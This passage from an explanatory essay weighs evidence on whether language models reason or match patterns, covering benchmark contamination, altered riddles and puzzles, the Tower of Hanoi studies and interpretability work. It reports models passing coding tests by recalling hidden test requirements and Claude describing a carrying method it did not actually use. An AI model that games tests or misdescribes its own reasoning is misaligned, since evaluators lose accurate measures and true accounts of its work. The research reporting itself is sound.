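Contamination had the opposite effect. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this setting was probably added in version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software, which suggests that its training data included the project's later history. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the gain over the previous six months. The gain may still be real, because earlier models may have passed some of the same tasks.

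OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns to see what they had memorized. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced specific parts of a task's description or solution. Gemini did so when given only the task's ID. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and might have given hints, but OpenAI used another model to check for this. The published examples are good evidence that each model had seen some of the tasks, but they don't show how many.

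Similar signs have appeared on Terminal-Bench, which tests how well models carry out tasks on a computer's command line. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, stated apparent rules from the hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks while working on them, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. Some of these may be informed guesses. When asked to list its instructions for harmonising a tune in the style of Bach, the model gave the permitted range of each voice, which the instructions had left out. The ranges matched the hidden tests, but music textbooks also give standard ranges.

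OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's audit of these tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks to be broken, and human engineers judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

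Some of the faults again caused correct solutions to fail. But the engineers also found tests so weak that incomplete solutions passed. This was their most common complaint for about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark. The best model passed 587 tasks, but the engineers judged only 482 to be sound, so by their count it passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests can explain at most 69 of those. To pass the rest, the model must have guessed or remembered what the hidden tests required, unless the engineers were too strict.

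### How much of the gain these faults explain

Contamination can easily decide which of two similar models ranks first, though it often doesn't. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) notes that scores on possibly contaminated tests may still correlate well with scores on fresh ones. But Baidu's fall from first to last shows that contamination can change a ranking of current models, so a lead of a few points on an old public test means little without further checks.

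But leaked questions explain essentially none of the long-term gains in Zhang and colleagues' study. GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, solved 0.9% of the old arithmetic problems and 0.7% of the new ones. GPT-4o solved 93.1% and 92.9%, an improvement of 92.2 points on both sets.

Broken tasks can't explain all of the improvement on SWE-bench Pro. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or about 417 more tasks passed. In the worst case, the earlier model failed all 249 broken tasks and the later one passed them all. The later model would still have passed about 168 more of the 482 sound tasks, a gain of 35 percentage points. Some of that gain could come from memory, since the projects are public. But when OpenAI tested for recall in February, it found far fewer signs of contamination than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete solution.

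Near-copies of test questions in the training data are the hardest fault to rule out. The 10–11 points that Spiesberger and colleagues measured are far too few to explain a gain of 92, but a laboratory that deliberately trained on thousands of imitation test questions might gain much more. The new arithmetic problems would not reveal this, because their writers copied the style of the old ones. A sceptic can therefore accept all these results and still argue that the models have learned the types of question used in tests, and would fail on questions changed in ways the training data did not cover.

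## Familiar problems altered or made longer

If claim C is right, models should do badly on a familiar problem when its details change or when it is longer than the examples they learned from. A system that applies a rule should handle both changes, apart from occasional slips. Researchers have tested both and found many errors, so most of the dispute is now about what the errors mean.

### Base 9, ciphers and kiwis

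Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took tasks that GPT-4 did well and changed an assumption behind each one. For example, addition in base 9 follows the same procedure as ordinary addition, except that each column carries at nine instead of ten. In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89, but in base 9 it is 100. The 7 and 2 make nine, so we write 0 and carry 1, and then 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly in base 10 but made many more mistakes in base 9. Its accuracy also fell when Wu and colleagues swapped the knights and bishops in chess, or had it work with a version of Python that counts from one instead of zero.

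GPT-4 still got many of the altered problems right, and a system that had not learned to carry would almost never get the right sum in base 9. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on narrow procedures that worked only for the usual version of a task.

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues expected language models, because they learn to predict likely text, to be less accurate when the right answer was an unlikely piece of text, even on tasks with a fixed rule. One task was to decode a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages that were likely sequences of words, but only 13% of the unlikely ones.

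Bayes' rule suggests why. The probability of a message, given its coded form, is proportional to

P(code | message) × P(message)

If someone decodes every letter exactly, the first factor is 1 for the right message and 0 for all others, so how likely the message was beforehand doesn't matter. Someone who decodes only roughly is left with several possible messages and chooses the most likely one. Judging by its errors, GPT-4 seems to decode roughly and fill the gaps using its knowledge of ordinary English. McCoy's group later tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and found that it did much better but was still more accurate on likely text.

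*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Accuracy varied between versions and tended to fall when the numbers changed. A separate test added a clause that did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Such clauses lowered accuracy by 17.5% to 65.7%, depending on the model.

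Almost every number in a school problem matters, so subtracting five looks like a habit learned from training examples, as claim C predicts. But the study did not test schoolchildren, who might well make the same mistake. All these models are also long out of date, so it would be more interesting to know whether models from 2026 still make this kind of error.

### Riddles without a trick

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one of the original riddles, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes three days after Friday.

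Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times, with instructions to give one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. A language model marked the replies, and its marks agreed closely with a person's on a sample of 240. The models got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. A group of 100 adults at Princeton University did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5% of them right compared with 50.5% of the genuine ones. In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick.

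Fascendini and colleagues also tested the models' memory by giving them the first 40% of each genuine riddle and asking for the rest word for word. The table shows five of the nine models.

| | Genuine riddles right | Altered riddles right | Riddles recited almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
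| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |

Across all nine models, the better a model remembered a riddle, the more often it solved that riddle and the less often it solved the altered version. We would expect this if the models often recall an answer instead of working it out. But a model can remember a riddle and still solve the altered version. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recited the same number of riddles, and Gemini still got 86% of the altered ones right. Gemini looked for a trick in only about 3% of the altered riddles, while Claude did so in more than three quarters.

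The comparison with people is not quite even. Each person answered three genuine and three altered riddles in random order, so they could notice that some questions had no trick. The models received each question separately. Fascendini and colleagues also excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, but they could not do the same for the models, which had memorized many of them. People make similar mistakes on questions they know too well. In a 1981 experiment, Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most people answered two, although they knew that the ark was Noah's.

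More importantly, the study ran every model without its reasoning mode, so it measures their nearly immediate answers and not what they would answer after working through the question. Immediate answers still matter because many people use the models this way, but claim C is about what the systems can do at all.

One could also defend the models' answers, since people rarely ask "How is that possible?" about something obviously possible, and suspecting a trick is therefore sensible. Fascendini and colleagues reply that the models still fail to check whether the question needs one. That fairly describes most of the errors, but it overgeneralizes about the models. On average they looked for a trick in 83% of the genuine riddles and 50% of the altered ones, so changing a few words did influence them.

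### Errors that people share

People did better than the models on altered riddles, but in other tests people and models make much the same mistakes. For *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) wrote 433 short questions about everyday situations, each with two possible answers. In one, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. Does the soup get warmer or colder? In another, a painting is north of Ali, who then turns around. Is the painting now north or south of him? Turning around doesn't move the painting, so it is still to the north.

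The 142 people in the main experiment got only 71% of the questions right. They did better when a city was north of Ali than when a painting was, even though the same reasoning applies to both. Small changes like this had similar effects on many of the 46 language models. Gemma 4 12B, a small model from Google, came closest to the human pattern, doing well and badly on the same categories of question as people did (a correlation of 0.89 across categories and formats). In a second experiment, people who saw a question again after getting it wrong often gave the same wrong answer, so inattention can't explain all the errors.

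Studdiford and Lupyan conclude, partly from experiments on the models' internal workings, that people and language models both rely heavily on pattern matching for everyday reasoning. On this view, a critic who takes such errors as proof that models don't reason would have to conclude that people don't reason either.

Some of the human errors may have another explanation. When asked about coffee on the table, 79% of people correctly said that it would get colder, but less than 1% did when asked about stew. People guessing would have been right about half the time, so nearly everyone must have understood the stew question in the same way. They probably assumed that a story which mentions stew and a stove is about cooking. That is a reasonable inference about the storyteller, much like suspecting a trick in something that sounds like a riddle.

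Comparing models with people can show that a test of reasoning is too strict. If people who can reason also fail it, a model's failure doesn't prove that the model can't reason. But people and models can make the same mistake for different reasons. Two pupils might both answer that Oliver has 185 kiwis, one because she always uses every number in the question and the other because he assumes that Oliver throws the small ones away.

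The comparison also doesn't measure who could do better with more effort. Studdiford and Lupyan point out that someone who gets the painting wrong can think again and see the mistake. A fair test of ability would let people and models take their time, use notes and check their answers. Some of the strongest models already avoid most of these errors. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, got 90% right and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 87%, both well above the human average. Their answers also resembled people's less closely.

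These results also matter for claim D. If people do much of their everyday reasoning by matching patterns, then relying on pattern matching doesn't by itself rule out general intelligence. The important question is whether a system can do anything else when the pattern misleads it, and a long problem with a known rule seems a good way to test this.

### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is an old puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs, the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. There is a simple method for any number of discs. To move n discs, first move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then move the largest disc to its destination, and finally move the n − 1 discs on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves this takes, then

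M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1

which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, or 2^n − 1 in general. No solution is shorter. Each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the solution but leaves the rule unchanged.

In June 2025 a team at Apple tested reasoning models on this puzzle and three others (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*). In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces in a row have to change places. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there too. The researchers could make each puzzle longer and check every move with a simulator. They ran each model 25 times on every size of puzzle, with up to 64,000 tokens per run.

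"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary model it was based on, on puzzles of different sizes. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which depended on the model and the puzzle, both kinds failed every time.

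Three further results made the paper famous. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, though they usually had plenty of tokens left. Models given the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping still failed at about the same size. Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but could not solve River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the models had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web.

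Marcus called the paper "pretty devastating" in BLOG@CACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* but admitted that many people also fail with eight discs. He saw it as support for an argument he had made since 1998, quoted in Futurism's *Puzzled by Puzzles*, that neural networks can generalise within the range of their training data but tend to break down beyond it. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was less impressed, and in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* he regarded the puzzles as a more thorough version of the trick questions that had long exposed failings in language models.

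### Replies and replications

The best-known reply was *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credited the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. It argued that the Apple study had mistaken a limit on output for a limit on reasoning, because a model that knows the method may still be unable to write out thousands of moves. It also pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, so a model that failed to solve them had made no mistake. Apple used a three-person boat whenever there were more than three pairs, and six or more pairs cannot all cross in a boat that size.

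The second objection is correct, but it doesn't explain why Claude failed with three pairs, since that puzzle has a solution. The first doesn't explain why failures began at around eight discs. If a move takes about ten tokens to write, eight discs need roughly 2,600 tokens, far below the limit of 64,000. Ten discs need 10,000 and twelve need 41,000, which also fit, though twelve discs would not if the model wrote the list twice, once in its reasoning and once in its answer.

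Dubach's *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike* describes another version of the objection, in which the models could write out hundreds of steps but don't. This would explain why they wrote less as the puzzles grew. A model that stops after 50 moves and describes how to continue has failed the task, but it may have learned the rule.

The reply also recommended accepting other forms of solution, such as a short program that prints the moves. Language models can write one easily, but textbooks have printed that program for decades, so a model may be reciting it. A long list of moves is better evidence that a model can carry out the method. Apple's result with the supplied method is also less surprising because the models almost certainly knew the method already. If they failed because they made mistakes in carrying it out, being told it again would not help.

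In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the experiments. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time to get around the output limit. The models still had trouble at around eight discs, so the limit was not the only cause. In River Crossing, the models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs once the researchers left out the impossible ones. These puzzles are easier than their size suggests, because that many pairs need a boat that holds at least four, which allows the same short routine to bring the pairs across one after another. The result still shows that a long solution is not necessarily a hard one for these models.

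*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) extended the approach to nine puzzles, each with at least five levels of difficulty, and six models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet again and several newer ones. All six models solved the first two levels of the Tower of Hanoi, some failed at the third, and only Google's Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. GPT-5 Pro did best overall, solving about 80% of all the puzzles. It handled logic problems up to level 6 but failed the Tower of Hanoi at level 4.

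Skill at one puzzle therefore did not guarantee skill at another. Utsho and colleagues take this as a sign that the models use separate tricks rather than general reasoning. But some of the differences come from the puzzles themselves. For Rubik's Cube, the models received the list of turns that had scrambled it, so they could solve it by undoing those turns in reverse order, without understanding anything about cubes. Every model passed the first three levels.

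Utsho and colleagues also proposed a way to tell reasoning from pattern matching. They argued that as a puzzle grows, a model that follows a procedure should get worse gradually, while one that matches patterns should collapse abruptly. Most of their models collapsed abruptly, but a formula in the same paper undermines this test.

### Why a collapse can look abrupt

Suppose a model knows the rule but makes a slip on a small share of its moves, independently each time. If p is the probability of getting one move right, the probability of getting all of them right is

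P(n) = p^(2^n − 1)

At 99.9% accuracy per move, the model solves the eight-disc puzzle 77% of the time, the ten-disc puzzle 36% of the time, and the twelve-disc puzzle less than 2% of the time.

| Accuracy per move | 5 discs (31 moves) | 8 discs (255) | 10 discs (1,023) | 12 discs (4,095) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% | 1.7% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% | 66% |

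Each extra disc doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the chance of success. Squaring a number close to 1 hardly changes it, since 0.97 squared is 0.94. But 0.77 drops to 0.60, then 0.36, 0.13 and 0.02. As discs are added, success stays high and then drops sharply, even though the model applies the same rule with the same accuracy on each move. An abrupt collapse therefore doesn't show by itself that a model never learned the rule.

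The same formula shows how much a model must improve to move the cliff. A model with an error rate of e per move has an even chance of finishing a puzzle of about 0.69/e moves. If the error rate falls to a tenth of its original value, the model has the same chance of finishing a puzzle ten times as long, but that puzzle has only about three more discs. A large drop in the error rate may therefore look like slow progress when we count discs.

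A constant error rate per move does not fully explain the models' failures in Apple's study. With ten discs, Claude often made its first mistake at around move 100, which suggests an error rate of about 1% per move. At that rate it would have solved only 73% of the puzzles with five discs, but it solved nearly all of them. With twelve discs it went wrong before move 50. So Claude seems to have made more errors per move when there were more discs.

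One possible reason is that more discs make the position harder to keep track of, which would trouble a person too. The model may also have made careless errors or stopped early. Or it may have relied on solutions for three, four or five discs that it had seen many times, and had seen far fewer for twelve. Only this last explanation matches claim C.

River Crossing is harder for the models' defenders to explain. A model that got 99.9% of its moves right would solve an 11-move puzzle 99% of the time, so Claude's failure can't have come from occasional errors adding up. It is good evidence that Claude lacked a method for the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggest this is because the puzzle is rare on the web, but that is less clear. The difficulty could also come from having to search for a safe move at every step, whereas the Tower of Hanoi has a fixed procedure.

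### Measuring errors per step

A model's error rate per step, and how that rate changes as the task gets longer, is a better test than the size at which the model collapses. A system that knows the rule but sometimes slips should have a low error rate that stays about the same, or rises slowly as there is more to track. A system that relies on remembered solutions should make almost no errors at familiar sizes and many more just beyond them. It should also do much worse from a random legal position than from the usual starting stack, since almost every published solution begins with the stack. Utsho and colleagues report only whether each whole solution was right, so their results can't show which kind of system a model is.

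Akshit Sinha and colleagues measured the error rate per step directly in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named words from the list and asked for a running total of their numbers. The task needs no planning, and every step is as easy as the first. Models that almost never got a single step wrong still became less accurate as the task went on. One reason was their own earlier mistakes. When the researchers put more errors into the record of previous steps, the models made more new ones.

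When language models added up numbers, they made more mistakes if their earlier totals were wrong. This looks like pattern matching, because a language model learns to continue text, and text that contains many mistakes usually goes on to contain more. A person would not get worse at adding because an earlier total was wrong. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning models were much less affected. Reasoning models could also carry out far more steps in one go, with GPT-5 completing more than 1,000. So at least one weakness that claim C predicts shrank with further training, without any change in the basic method.

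Elliot Meyerson and colleagues went much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They used a small OpenAI model without a reasoning mode to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The final solution had no mistakes. Their software gave the model the method, the current position and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the position it would lead to. The software repeated each question until one answer had come up a set number of times more than any other, then used the position from that answer in the next question.

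Voting works well if mistakes are independent. If p is the chance that a single answer is right and all wrong answers agree with each other, the chance that the wrong answer gets k votes ahead first is

(1 − p)^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

For p = 0.99 and k = 4, this is about one in 100 million. A model that gets one move in a hundred wrong would then complete all 1,048,575 moves without an error about 99% of the time. Voting would not have helped if the model had made the same mistake every time it met a certain kind of position, so the result suggests that its errors were mostly random.

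There are about 3.5 billion legal positions with 20 discs, so the model cannot have memorised the right move for each one. It applied a rule to positions it had never seen, which a pattern matcher as defined in claim C could not do. But people supplied the rule, and the software split the task into single moves and put each one to a vote. The models Apple tested had to write out the whole solution in one go, and this experiment doesn't show that a language model can do that over a million moves. We also can't tell from the list of moves whether the model compared disc sizes at each step or used a cruder shortcut that happened to give the right answer.

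## What trained networks compute inside

Correct answers alone can't settle claim C, because very different mechanisms can produce the same ones. Suppose a network answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. It may have stored that sum with many others, effectively in a lookup table. It may combine rough rules, such as "the answer is in the nineties" and "a 6 and a 9 give a last digit of 5". Or it may follow a general procedure, such as adding column by column and carrying. A lookup table fails on every sum it has not stored. Rough rules work on many new sums but not all, and a correct procedure works on every sum.

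Researchers can read and change every number inside a network, so they can look for the mechanism directly. In a large model this means searching billions of unlabeled numbers, so some theorists have tried to work out what a network must be from how it learns.

### Networks as kernel machines

One such argument says that every neural network is, underneath, a method from the 1990s. Kernel machines, of which the support vector machine is the best known, keep some of their training examples and compare each new case with them:

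y = g(Σ a_i K(x, x_i) + b)

Here x is the new case and the x_i are the training examples. The kernel K gives a high number for similar pairs, a_i sets how much example i counts, b is a constant, and g is an optional final step. A kernel machine that prices houses would add up contributions from houses already sold, and the most similar houses would count most.

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved that training by gradient descent always leads to something close to this form. Each small training step changes the parameters that affect the output for some example x_i. If the same parameters also affect the output for x, that output moves too, by an amount proportional to ∇y(x)·∇y(x_i). (∇y(x) is the gradient of the output for x, instead of the loss.) Adding up these products over the whole of training gives the kernel:

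K(x, x_i) = ∫ ∇y(x)·∇y(x_i) dt

The trained network's output is then the untrained network's output plus one contribution from each training example. Domingos concluded that deep networks memorise their data and match new cases against it. He thought this explained why they can fail badly on cases far from any training example.

The usual reply is that the network learns the kernel itself. Someone chooses K before training a standard support vector machine, whereas the gradients in Domingos's formula change with the parameters, so training determines which cases count as similar. Domingos points out that inputs far apart can be close under this kernel, such as inputs at different peaks of a sine wave. He still holds that training only selects from features that the network's designers built in, but he acknowledges that a_i and b depend on x in his formula, unlike in an ordinary kernel machine.

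A more basic problem is that the theorem holds for networks that have learned a rule as well as for those that have not. Take the model y = wx, starting from w = 0, with two training examples: x = 1 with y = 2, and x = 2 with y = 4. Gradient descent on the squared error ends at w = 2. For a linear model the kernel reduces to the product of the two inputs, and the trained model is

y = 0.4 × (1·x) + 0.8 × (2·x) = 2x

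This weighted comparison with two stored examples is also the rule "double the number". For x = 1,000, far outside the training data, it gives 2,000. So a network can be a kernel machine and still apply a rule that holds for unfamiliar cases. The proof also assumes infinitely small steps and ordinary gradient descent. Domingos expects it to extend to other variants but has not proved this.

### How far n-gram rules go

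A similar argument comes from comparing transformers with n-gram models, which predict the next word from counts of word sequences. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) measured how often rules based on such counts make the same prediction as a transformer. Nguyen trained a 160-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. Each rule uses up to seven of the latest tokens, and for each token it can require that token, ignore it or accept any token in its place. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule accepts any word in place of "tired" and looks up what usually followed "the [any word] dog".

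This gives 378 rules. For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities came closest to the transformer's. On new stories, the rule and the transformer agreed on the most likely next token up to 79% of the time. With a larger model trained on Wikipedia, they agreed 68% of the time.

These figures overstate how well the rules predict the transformer's output, because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the prediction it had to match. He also tried a single rule fixed in advance, which finds the longest run of recent tokens (up to seven) that occurs in the training data and predicts from what followed it. That rule agreed with the transformer only 56.7% of the time. The rest of the agreement depends on choosing the right rule for each prediction, and the counts don't explain how a transformer would do that. Nguyen therefore says his rules describe the predictions but don't explain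 them.

Many words in a children's story are also easy to guess. A model could match n-gram counts on four tokens out of five and still compute the fifth, such as the answer to a sum, in a quite different way. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) reports that transformers learn n-gram tables with arbitrary probabilities less well than simple counting does, which is evidence that they make poor lookup tables. Nguyen himself thinks that the best language models go well beyond n-gram rules, for instance when they write a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics.

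### Addition on a circle

Neither argument settles what a particular network computes, so researchers have to take the network apart to find out. The most complete example is a tiny transformer that learned to add, described in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). It added numbers from 0 to 112 on a loop, where 112 is followed by 0, so 55 + 71 is 13 (126 minus 113). The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums.

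A neural network trained on a set of sums soon got all of them right and most others wrong, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such delayed generalisation grokking.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network had come to treat each number as the position of a hand on a clock. It mainly used five clocks that run at different speeds. On one of them, each unit moves the hand by 14/113 of a full turn, and 55 + 71 works like this:

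1. The number 55 moves the hand through 6 full turns and 92/113 of another, to an angle of 293.1°. The number 71 moves it to 286.7°.
2. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them using the identity cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. Here that gives 0.39 × 0.29 − 0.92 × 0.96 = −0.77, which is the cosine of 219.8°, the position of the sum. A matching identity gives the sine.
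3. The network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between its position and the position of the sum. The number 13 is also at 219.8°, so it gets the highest possible score, 1.
4. The network adds up the scores from all five clocks. This is necessary because on the first clock, 21 is only 1/113 of a turn from 13 and scores 0.998. If all five clocks count equally, 13 scores 5, while 21 scores 1.4 and 14 scores −2.0.

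To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's output. The loss rose sharply when they removed any one of the five clocks, and fell by 70% when they removed everything except the five clocks.

They also used the clocks to follow the network through training. It memorised the training sums during the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, the clocks gradually formed while its score on new sums hardly improved. The network then lost the memorised answers, and the score jumped. The cause seems to be weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, because the clocks need smaller parameters than the memorised sums do. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never learned to generalise.

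Other researchers describe this as a competition between two mechanisms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts how they correctly predicted that a network which has learned the procedure can return to memorising if training continues with too few examples.

This general procedure counts against claim C, since nobody taught the network trigonometry and 70% of the sums were left out of its training data. But the network handles only 113 numbers, has one task, and was trained on the same few thousand examples thousands of times. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes transformers that solve the same task with a different procedure, nicknamed "Pizza".

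### The board inside Othello-GPT

Language models learn about the world from text, without direct access to it. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) recreates this situation on a small scale with the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must flip at least one of the opponent's discs by trapping it between two of the player's own. The researchers trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only lists of moves such as "E3", with no board or rules.

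The network's top choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when the researchers removed every training game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

To find out whether the network keeps track of the board, Li and colleagues used a probe, a small separate network trained to predict the contents of each square from Othello-GPT's internal numbers. The best probe got 1.7% of the squares wrong, compared with about 26% for the same method on an untrained network. Simple linear probes got more than 20% wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later showed that they failed because the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. Linear probes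 work too when they are trained to predict whose disc is on each square instead of its color.

A successful probe shows only that the information is there, and the network might not use it. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues changed that information. In one example, they adjusted the network's internal numbers until the probe's output for the disc on E6 changed from white to black, while the list of moves stayed the same. The network then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. Across 1,000 such changes, it made an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. Its original predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors on the altered boards.

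The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce and found an average of 0.06 errors. This is hard to explain by similarity to training games, because none of them contained such a board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all seven had learned the layout of the board.

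### How language models do arithmetic

Ordinary language models learn arithmetic from whatever sums occur in their training text, and the mechanism is messier. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four models, including two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. They gave a model a problem such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced the activity of one part of the network with that part's activity on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If the answer changed, that part was involved in the calculation.

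In the later layers of the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons per layer (single units in the network's non-linear steps) were enough to get the answers right. Most of them responded to a simple pattern. For example, one became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and others when a number was even. When the right answer was 158, each active neuron slightly raised its score. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91% of the important neurons to a rough rule like these. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points.

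"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" reports that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rough rules that is neither a lookup table nor the method taught in school. The paper also cites work suggesting that Othello-GPT finds legal moves with many such rules. If so, a network can represent the board accurately and still use rough rules to work with it.

Like the rules in the language models, the clocks provide weak clues that have to be combined. A single clock barely distinguishes 13 from 21, so the network adds up five such clues to get the answer. But unlike the clocks, which work for every pair of numbers, the rules have gaps. For example, a neuron that usually responds when the first number is even may not respond to 226. When a model got a sum wrong, as many rules applied as usual, but their combined support for the right answer was weaker.

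The models had little chance to learn the school method. Llama 3 receives every number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it doesn't get the separate digits it would need for carrying. Nikankin and colleagues admit that models processing numbers one digit at a time might work differently. The models they tested also had to answer without writing out any steps.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. They traced how it computes 36 + 59. One set of features (patterns of activity with a recognisable meaning) estimates the rough size of the sum, another looks up that a 6 and a 9 give a last digit of 5, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described carrying the one. So a model's explanation of its reasoning can be quite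 different from the computation that produced the answer.

The same study found a two-step inference. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then used them to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. If the model had only stored "Dallas" with "Austin", the swap would not have changed the answer. The model also had a weaker direct link from Dallas to Austin, so it was using a stored association and a chain of two facts at the same time. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so these examples may be clearer than most.

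### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

The strongest evidence against the optimistic reading comes from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law of gravity. Johannes Kepler worked out in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet that weakens with the square of the distance. The same law also explains falling apples and tides.

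Researchers trained a network on simulated solar systems, and it predicted orbits well even in systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a few examples that gave the force on a planet at each point. A network that had learned Newton's law would need only a few examples to predict the other forces correctly, but this network's predictions were badly wrong. The researchers also used a program to search for a formula that fit those predictions. The formula it found made no physical sense, and it changed depending on which group of solar systems they tested.

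They also tried the method on Othello. After further training on new tasks, the networks tended to treat two boards alike if the same moves were legal on both, even when the discs were different. So although Li and colleagues found that Othello-GPT uses its internal board to predict moves, a network may not be able to use that board for anything else.

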